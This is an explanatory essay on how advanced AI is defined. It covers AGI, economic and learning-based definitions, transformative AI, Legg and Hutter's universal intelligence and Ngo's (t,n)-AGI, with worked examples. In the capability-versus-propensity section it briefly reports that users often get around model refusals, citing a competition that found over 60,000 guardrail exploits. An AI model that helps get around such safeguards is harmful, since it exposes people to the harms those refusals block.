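# Defining advanced AI systems: AGI, (t,n)-AGI and other capability thresholds

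## What is being defined, and what depends on it

An advanced AI system is, loosely, one with abilities broad or strong enough that people want to treat it differently from ordinary software. There is no agreed threshold. Researchers, companies and governments use many overlapping terms for such systems, including "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review by LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, covers 101 definitions of 69 such terms.

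The choice of definition has practical consequences. A risk assessor at an AI company has to know when a new model calls for stronger safeguards, and a legislator has to say which systems a law covers. A contract lawyer may have to specify what event changes a deal. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, for example, depended on what would happen if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI*.

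The same system can easily meet one of these definitions and not another. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structure of biological molecules. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count models of this kind as general-purpose AI because developers can adapt them to a variety of tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. But AlphaFold 3 is far from meeting any definition of AGI that requires the human range of cognitive work.

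Companies also set different thresholds for the same ability. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Anthropic's first threshold for AI research required that a system could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's first threshold required that people had already used the system to speed up AI development substantially. A model that could do the junior researcher's job but had never been used for research would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

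A poorly worded definition can defeat the purpose of a law. LawAI gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, whose drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a bombardment system that could send warheads through space without technically placing them in orbit. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second, which officials had to revise six times within a decade as chips improved. Each definition relied on a proxy for the danger, and new technology made that proxy inadequate. Courts in many jurisdictions also interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which for "advanced AI" may differ from what experts meant.

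LawAI suggests asking what a definition is for, whether building the technology, studying its effects on society, or regulating it, rather than looking for the best definition. This seems right. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, makes a related point in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

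### One model, many tasks

Capability thresholds were easier to identify when engineers built one system per task, because they could test a chess program simply by having it play chess. Foundation models changed this. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name for models that developers train once on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks.

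Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing pieces of a very large body of text, images or other data. One standard exercise is to fill in a hidden word, as in "I like ___ sprouts". After each error, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Nobody has to label the data by hand, so developers can use far more of it than before. In the second stage, adaptation, developers train the model further on a specialist subject or reward it for good answers. Sometimes a plain-language instruction is enough. Given only a description of a task, GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, could passably do many things its developers had never explicitly trained it to do. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because such a model is an unfinished base shared by many later systems,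 and they warned that those systems inherit its defects.

This undermined the old division between narrow and general AI in two ways. First, developers no longer have a complete list of what a model can do, and they discover some abilities only after training. Second, the range of tasks a model can attempt is a poor guide to how well it does them. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged": in early 2026, leading systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Such a system is not narrow, but it also fits poorly with the older picture of a general intelligence that does everything about as well as a person.

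*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers how a regulator could use foundation models as the threshold, identifying them by the breadth of their training data and the range of tasks they suit. A large scrape of the web counts as broad data, unlike a set of weather records, and a language model has many more uses than a model that only writes music. But "broad" has no precise meaning, so the paper suggests listing model types or behaviours that would qualify a model automatically. Such a list might separate language models from weather models well enough, though it doesn't help rank one language model against another, which is most of what a risk assessor now needs to do. For this reason, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) argue in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that generality has to come with a measure of performance, since a model may attempt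 a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, but often get them wrong.

### Computation and the harness

What a model can do depends on how much computation it gets and on the software around it, so it has no single fixed level of capability.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. If a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds) and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 8.6 × 10^6, or roughly 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which helps explain its appeal as a legal threshold.

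Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, and the user can vary it greatly. The model can answer at once or write out a long chain of intermediate steps first, and many copies can attempt the problem in parallel. Ten copies running for an hour use 600 times as much computation as one copy running for a minute. Two honest testers can therefore report different abilities for the same model because one allowed it more computation. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from inference compute and from training after pre-training, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and training runs.

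The harness is the software around a model. A language model on its own turns an input into an output and stops. To do a day's work on a computer, it needs tools, some form of memory, and a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and resumes work. People still use the term loosely, and many say "scaffold" or "scaffolding" for much the same thing. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* began when one contributor was puzzled that researchers at a 2026 machine-learning conference could not give him a single explanation of the two words.

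Whether an AI counts as able to do a task can depend on whether the definition covers the model alone or the whole system. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication may get it right every time when the system around it includes a calculator. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two, classing GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with web access, a chat interface and other components.

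### Capability, propensity and consciousness

In safety research, a system's capability is what it can do when people set it up and prompt it well. Its propensity is how likely it is to use a capability in a given way. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that has the capability to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but lacks the propensity to do so.

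The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in psychological testing for the probability that a test taker succeeds at a task:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability of success depends on the gap between them. This probability never falls as ability rises, and it is one half when ability equals difficulty. With a = 1, an ability two units above the difficulty gives a probability of 88%.

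Unlike capabilities, many propensities can be too strong as well as too weak for a task. Suppose a system that likes red has to pick the fuller of two pots, a red one holding $100 and a blue one holding $101. Even a slight preference for red leads it to the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model success by multiplying two curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, so that success is likely only while the propensity stays within a band set by the task. They tested this on six families of language models, raising and lowering tendencies such as risk aversion, and predicted the models' behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. A capability threshold can therefore sensibly take the form "at least this much",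 but for many propensities no single minimum would be enough.

Predicting harm requires knowing both a system's capabilities and its propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says that capabilities show which harms are possible, and propensities bear on how likely they are. Safety thresholds still rely heavily on capabilities because determined users can often get around propensities such as refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Someone planning for the worst case therefore has good reason to assume that somebody will eventually get a system to do whatever it can. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that propensities will matter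 more as limits on ability stop preventing dangerous behaviour. This is a fair argument for measuring both, though users would still be able to get around refusals just as easily.

Capability is also an awkward measure, because a success proves that a system can do something, but a failure may only mean that the tester prompted it badly or gave it a weak harness. According to the 2026 Singapore document, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

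Consciousness is a separate matter. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI, partly because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, adds a safety argument that a system able to plan, manipulate or deceive poses the same risks whether it really understands or only matches elaborate patterns. For example, an AI system that finds a hole in a bank's software is a threat to the bank whether or not the system is conscious.

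Still, the way a system reached an answer can be evidence of what it will be able to do next. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that popular exam-style tests cannot distinguish a machine repeating its training data from one with flexible ability, so a score may mean much less for an AI system than for a human candidate. Her objection applies to weak tests, but not to defining advanced AI by capability, provided that "can do" covers new tasks outside the exam.

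A system can be dangerous without being general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a narrow capability can have large consequences when it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision, and that several moderate abilities may together enable effective action in the right workflow. A test for AGI and a test for danger can therefore identify different systems.

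### Where the words came from

"Human-level AI" is the oldest of the common terms. AI researchers have discussed the idea since the field began (Muehlhauser 2013, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*), and people still often use the term interchangeably with AGI.

"Narrow AI" means a system built for specific tasks. The futurist Ray Kurzweil contrasted it with "strong AI", but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel found the contrast unsatisfactory because Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning.

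The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take a person's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He added that they did not have to be "conscious".

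The term caught on only after others coined it again. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a book title less provocative than "Real AI", and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011) tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and admits to doubts about the phrase, since no real intelligence is totally general. Some colleagues took it as an insult. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative" for everyone doing more limited work.

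The usual definition of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 used the term for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. "Transformative AI" is instead defined by the size of AI's effect on the world.

### What a definition has to fix

A book title needs no pass mark, but a safeguard, a statute or a contract does. CeSIA complains that familiar wordings, including the one in OpenAI's charter about outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", leave too much open for anyone to apply them. To be usable, a definition has to settle seven things:

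- What is counted. It could be performance on tasks, economic value, the ability to learn new skills, or the effect on society.
- Which humans the system has to match. Morris and colleagues compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill, so people who cannot write English drop out of the comparison for English writing.
- How much time those humans get. An expert with a minute and an expert with a month are very different opponents, and Richard Ngo's (t,n)-AGI, which sets a system against n people working together for time t, makes both numbers explicit.
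- Which tasks belong in the comparison. Most definitions keep to cognitive work, but the psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed a set of tests that includes cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, for which a system would need a body.
- What the pass mark is. This usually takes two numbers, as in CeSIA's example of a system that outperforms 75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks.
- What resources the system may use, including its inference compute, the number of copies and the harness. The human side needs the same treatment, since a programmer without a search engine is a weaker opponent.
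- Who judges the result. The developer knows the system best and often has the most money riding on the answer; an outside tester, a regulator or a court may have to work with less access.

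## Choosing what to measure: performance, economic value, learning or impact

Whether an AI system qualifies as AGI can depend solely on what the definition measures. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Judged on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under one based on how efficiently a system learns. It was undecided under an economic definition because evidence was lacking that the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another judge might reach different verdicts. But better evidence about the systems wouldn't make these definitions agree, because they measure different quantities.

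### General performance

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the most general performance definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula.

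An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a job. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will learn this after some rounds and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn them from the rewards.

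The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where:

- π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string almost never has a short program.
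- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is best. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

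A toy case with three environments and invented numbers shows how the sum works. Real environments would need many more bits.

| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner | Learner with longer memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for pressing the same button every time | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for alternating between two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
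| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.001** | **0.275** | **0.325** |

The chess program comes last, even though it plays perfectly, because it can do only one complicated thing. The learner with a longer memory beats the simple learner because it can connect its current action with its previous one and so discover the alternating pattern. Legg and Hutter argue for the same ranking when they compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with two basic learning programs.

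This measure is attractive because it puts every possible agent on one continuous scale without using humans as the yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still uses it this way. The paper calculates no scores, but uses the idea of a continuum to explain why it can discuss AGI and superintelligence without drawing an exact line between them.

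Nobody can calculate the score, because K is not computable. To prove that a program is the shortest one describing an environment, you would have to run every shorter program and check that none of them also describes it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish a program that will never stop from one that hasn't stopped yet. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random.

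*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) approximates the score by testing agents in environments generated by random programs, written in a small language with eight basic symbols. Random bits are more likely to produce a short program than a long one, so the sampling favours simple environments without calculating K. The test cuts off any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round. It also runs each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. The test works, but it leaves out slow environments, and many of the rest resemble the abstract puzzles in an IQ test.

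A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter thought this a minor matter, since translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. But suppose the language in the toy case has a built-in command for chess, so that chess takes 1 bit and the two button games take 11 and 12. The chess program now scores 0.5 and the learner with the longer memory about 0.0006. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of language can distort any agent's score in this way. In one language they constructed, the most heavily weighted environment gives no further reward once an agent departs from a chosen way of behaving. With the right language, any behaviour a computer could follow can score almost the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent that was supposed to be perfect, scores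 almost the minimum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" without a natural choice of language, which nobody has found.

The weights themselves have also drawn objections. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a more practical complaint, that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They suggest one could limit the set to tasks of present and future human interest, though a strict limit would sacrifice many of the theory's guarantees.

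Every usable performance definition replaces the infinite set in Legg and Hutter's definition with something like a finite range of things people do. Levels of AGI does this, as does the psychometric definition, which borrows its categories from human intelligence testing. Somebody then has to choose the tasks, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

### Economic value

One way to choose which tasks to measure is by their economic value. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test whether a system meets this definition, you would list the work people do, find out what each kind is worth, and check where the system does it better. Wages provide an existing measure for weighting each task. The result is also directly relevant to questions that governments and investors already ask, such as how many jobs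 could change.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that the definition leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Suppose an economy consists of 10 surgeons earning $500,000 each and 90 bookkeepers earning $40,000 each. A system that can do only the bookkeeping covers 90% of the jobs but about 42% of the pay, so it meets the definition if "most" is measured by jobs but not if it is measured by pay.

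A threshold based on economic value also shifts as prices change. Once software does bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping makes up a smaller share of the economy, and a system's ability to do it adds less to its score. If testers use current prices, a system could keep improving and never reach "most" economically valuable work, so a workable version needs prices from a fixed base year. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a test would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks. The test would also miss some safety risks, since the ability to help someone build a bioweapon has no legitimate market and would add nothing to the score.

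Expert surveys use a related idea, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. It defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Another question concerned "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, to which the researchers fitted a curve. The average of these curves reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

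This gap is very odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three surveys of the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey of 352 researchers, puts full automation 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap between the two forecasts, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have thought of physical work when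 they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions. All of these explanations seem plausible, and each would mean that the gap came largely from the wording and order of the questions.

The way the question was asked also affected the forecasts. When Grace and colleagues fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the forecast for HLMI was 17 years away; when they fixed the years and asked for probabilities, it was 34. The choice of threshold can have just as large an effect. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems could automate 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median answers were 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. Definitions of HLMI also vary. Sarma and colleagues quote an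 older one that requires only that systems can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans.

The 2023 dates are now mostly of historical interest. The same respondents gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 OpenAI had used AI to prove that solutions can break down in the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

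The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer survey conducted in April and May 2026, uses a much better definition because it specifies the base year, the human comparison, the share of tasks and the price. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, with human performance fixed at its 2025 level. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that did everything better than people at twice the cost would therefore qualify here but would not count as HLMI.

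The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the previous year's exercise gave a median of 2030 for AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task. That definition leaves out physical work and cost, but the two surveys also reached different people, so it is hard to say how much of the 20-year difference comes from the definition. The later dates may be too late. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that experts had underestimated the pace, and superforecasters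 even more so.

### Learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it with enough practice data or hand-written rules. The resulting system can excel at a task and still be helpless when the task changes. Legg and Hutter had made a similar point about chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

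Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", in the wording that Goldfeder and colleagues quote. The scope is the range of tasks in question. Efficiency depends on three further terms:

- Priors are whatever relevant knowledge the system has before it starts on a task, such as rules that its designers built in.
- Experience is the practice or data it gets while learning the task.
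- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system could have picked up from its priors and practice.

Stripped of its details, his formula gives a system credit for reaching a certain level of skill in proportion to

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and averages this over the tasks in scope. Suppose two systems learn a new card game equally well. Each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. One needs 90 units of practice and scores 0.5/100 = 0.005. The other needs only 10 and scores 0.5/20 = 0.025, so it counts as five times as intelligent on this task even though the two now play equally well.

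Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures these quantities by the length of the shortest program, so his full formula is not computable. His practical substitute is ARC-AGI, a series of tests, now in its third version, made up of puzzles whose rules are new to the test taker. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. A test like this can expose a system that has only memorised many answers.

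The formula is much harder to apply to a foundation model, because the model has already trained on a large part of the internet and it isn't clear how much of that counts as experience with the task being tested. If the training data included thousands of similar puzzles, a new puzzle may be fairly familiar to the model. Outsiders usually can't check whether the data included them.

Even a perfect measure of learning would leave out what a system can already do. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult can do far more today. A risk assessor mostly has to worry about current ability, because a system that was slow and inefficient at learning to attack power stations can still attack them.

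Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet about learning but want to drop generality as the goal. They argue that humans seem general only because we don't notice what we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the greatest chess player in history, yet a program that easily beats him is not especially hard to write. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which means a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure how quickly it acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to do best, since an AI that had to fold laundry as well as proteins would probably be worse at proteins than a specialist.

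Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to the argument about humans. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough of any of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since they disagree mainly about what "general" should mean.

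The paper's argument that generality is infeasible is weaker. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. But the theorem gives every problem equal weight, and the problems in the world don't seem to be an even sample of all logically possible ones. Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple, regular environments, where some methods are better than others. Goldfeder and colleagues also fault Legg and Hutter for emphasising ability over adaptability. This seems unfair, because an agent that learns slowly in Legg and Hutter's framework loses reward while it learns.

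Superhuman adaptable intelligence also has problems as a threshold. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined "utility", so nobody can yet say which tasks outside the human range a system has to learn. "Speed" could mean hours, examples or computation, and a system might be fast by one measure and slow by another. The proposal also still relies on generality. A system that could learn to beat people at anything people do would meet most definitions of AGI once it had done the learning, and testers would still need a broad sample of tasks to check for that ability.

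### Impact

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2016. Sarma and colleagues paraphrase his definition as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often make this more precise by requiring a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Such a change would be hard to miss, because an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three.

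This threshold doesn't require human-like breadth. A few systems limited to chemistry, materials science and chip design might speed up research enough to qualify. Karnofsky later described one such route, a process that automates scientific and technological advancement. Breadth alone may not be enough either, since a system with the full range of human abilities might change very little if it were too expensive to run or if governments kept it out of most workplaces.

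The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey hints that experts see AGI and a change on the scale of agriculture as separate events. The institute asked experts how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10. The same panel's median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2039 was only 25%, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. Comparing an average with a median is rough, but the experts seem to consider an agriculture-sized change by about 2040 at least as likely as AGI.

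Impact can only be measured after it happens. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and its measurable effect on society. The delays can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but economic statistics would still lag behind the systems responsible. People would also disagree about how much of the change AI had caused. A safeguard triggered only when the effects of transformative AI appeared in growth figures would almost certainly come too late.

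### Matching the unit to the decision

LawAI's advice to ask what a definition is for also applies to choosing what to measure, which should depend on the decision at stake. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that policy triggers should reflect the objective and the relative downsides of acting too early and too late. They cite 2024 wargames in which participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

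For a company deciding how heavily to guard a new model, the relevant measure is performance on tasks that could cause harm. The company can measure this before release, which matters because a mistake may be irreversible. Speed of learning is also useful to measure, because a model that learns quickly may perform better than its test results suggest as soon as users start teaching it. For a labour ministry planning retraining or benefits, economic value is a better measure. The ministry can watch employment and wages as they change, and responding a year late is harmful but usually not disastrous. A definition based on economic value should specify a base year, a share of tasks and a price, as the 2026 survey did.

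Learning efficiency makes most sense as a target for researchers who want to know whether a new method is better or was just given more data. Impact suits long-range planning, such as estimating what public finances would look like if growth rose tenfold, but it is a poor trigger for any precaution.

When one law or policy has to serve several of these purposes, it is probably better to write separate definitions than to stretch one. A statute could require security measures when a model passes a test of dangerous skills and start a jobs programme when wages in the affected occupations fall. Legislators would not have to decide whether either event means that AGI has arrived.

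## Setting the human comparison: time, group size and (t,n)-AGI

"Human-level" performance depends on how much time people have and how many of them work together. No programmer can write an operating system in an afternoon, but a large team can write one in a few years. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, therefore proposed specifying both the time and the number of people when comparing an AI with humans. He wanted to replace a yes-or-no threshold for AGI with a continuous scale.

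### The ladder from one second to one year

In Ngo's terms, a t-AGI does better at most cognitive tasks than most human experts can do in time t. He illustrates this with tasks for six values of t:

| t | Examples of what the system must do better than experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects in images, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, look up facts, blur an image in Photoshop |
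| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, give legal opinions |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps, run experiments, review scientific papers |
| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise large projects, become proficient in new fields, write an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

In 2023 he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

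The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo explained in a reply to a comment that he is comparing what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. A system that takes a week to write a better legal opinion than lawyers can write in an hour would therefore pass. *What is the t-AGI framework?*, a summary on the volunteer-run site AISafety.info, instead gives both the expert and the AI one second in its example.

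Ngo's wording also leaves unclear whether the list of tasks changes with t. If it stays the same, the one-second threshold is far too easy to meet, because nobody can negotiate a business deal in a second and a system could outperform people by producing one sensible paragraph. His examples suggest that he means tasks people can usually do in about time t. That makes much more sense, but anyone using the definition in a contract would have to specify that reading.

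Most systems are better at some tasks than at others of the same length. Suppose a system beats most experts at 80% of one-hour tasks, 55% of one-day tasks and 30% of one-month tasks. It counts as a one-day AGI, because one day is the longest of these times at which it beats most experts on most tasks. It would still count as one if it failed badly at some one-minute tasks.

Ngo chose time as the scale because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very difficult. Humans still struggle with it, even though he assumes that evolution selected strongly for it. One commenter doubted the evolutionary argument, since people may have had only about 50,000 years to adapt to long, abstract projects. Ngo also argues that a language model gets further from its training data the longer it works on something, and that practice on long tasks is expensive. If a model working at human speed needs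 10,000 attempts to learn a task, a one-minute task takes about a week of work in total, and a one-month task takes more than 800 years. Developers can run many attempts in parallel, but they still have to pay for all of them and wait a month for the first results.

The comparison is with experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks. Beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little when most have barely tried either. Ngo doubts that the exact standard of expertise matters much, but it could matter more than he expects, since AISafety.info defines an expert as anyone capable of doing the task, which for chess might include every casual player.

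### From one expert to n people

Ngo expected that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs would be far better than any human at tasks that take only time t. For example, a system that can beat experts who have 100 hours should easily beat anybody at a one-hour task. He added a second number, n, to describe such superhuman performance. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t.

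The two definitions use different quantifiers:

- t-AGI: for most cognitive tasks, and for most experts in each task, the system does better than the expert does in time t.
- (t,n)-AGI: for most cognitive tasks, and for every group of n humans, the system does better than the group does in time t.

In (t,n)-AGI, n is the number of people in the group, not the number of tasks. The requirement that the system be broadly capable comes from the phrase "most cognitive tasks", which Ngo doesn't repeat in the group definition but presumably means to keep.

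Changing "most" to "any" makes (t,1)-AGI a stricter standard than t-AGI, even though the group has only one member, because the system has to beat the best person in the world at most tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 experts in tax law and a system writes better one-day opinions than 990 of them. If it does about as well in most other fields, it is a one-day AGI. But it isn't a (1 day, 1)-AGI, because a few people in each field still beat it.

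The meaning of "beats any human" depends on the order of the quantifiers. Imagine 100 tasks, each with five specialists who beat the system at that task and at nothing else. Every person loses to the system on at least 99 tasks, so in one sense it beats any human. Yet it isn't the best at any task, and if those five specialists are the only experts in each task, it isn't even a t-AGI. Ngo uses "any human" in this weaker sense in one of his forecasts, where AI has to beat each person across many domains but doesn't have to beat the best person in each. A definition of superintelligence should be applied one task at a time, by checking whether any group can beat the system at that task.

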